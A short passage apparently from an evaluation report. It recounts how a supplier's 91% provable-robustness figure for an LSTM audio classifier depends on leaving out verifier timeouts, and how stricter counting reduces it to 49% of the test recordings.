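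The test set had 250 recordings, of which the network classified 200 correctly. The verifier timed out on 20 of these, and the supplier left them out:

| Way of counting | Recordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| the supplier's | 164 of 180 | 91% |
| timeouts count as failures | 164 of 200 | 82% |
| only margins of at least 0.06 count | 123 of 200 | 62% |
| misclassified recordings count as failures | 123 of 250 | 49% |

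The supplier had also used certified training, so the guarantee came with a loss of accuracy. This LSTM gets 80% of the recordings right, compared with 88% for an ordinary one.

The results still support the claim that the network classifies 49% of the test recordings correctly and provably keeps those classifications under changes of up to three audio steps. Even this claim applies to the product only if the product's scores never differ from those of the 32-bit version by more than 0.03, the largest difference measured so far.
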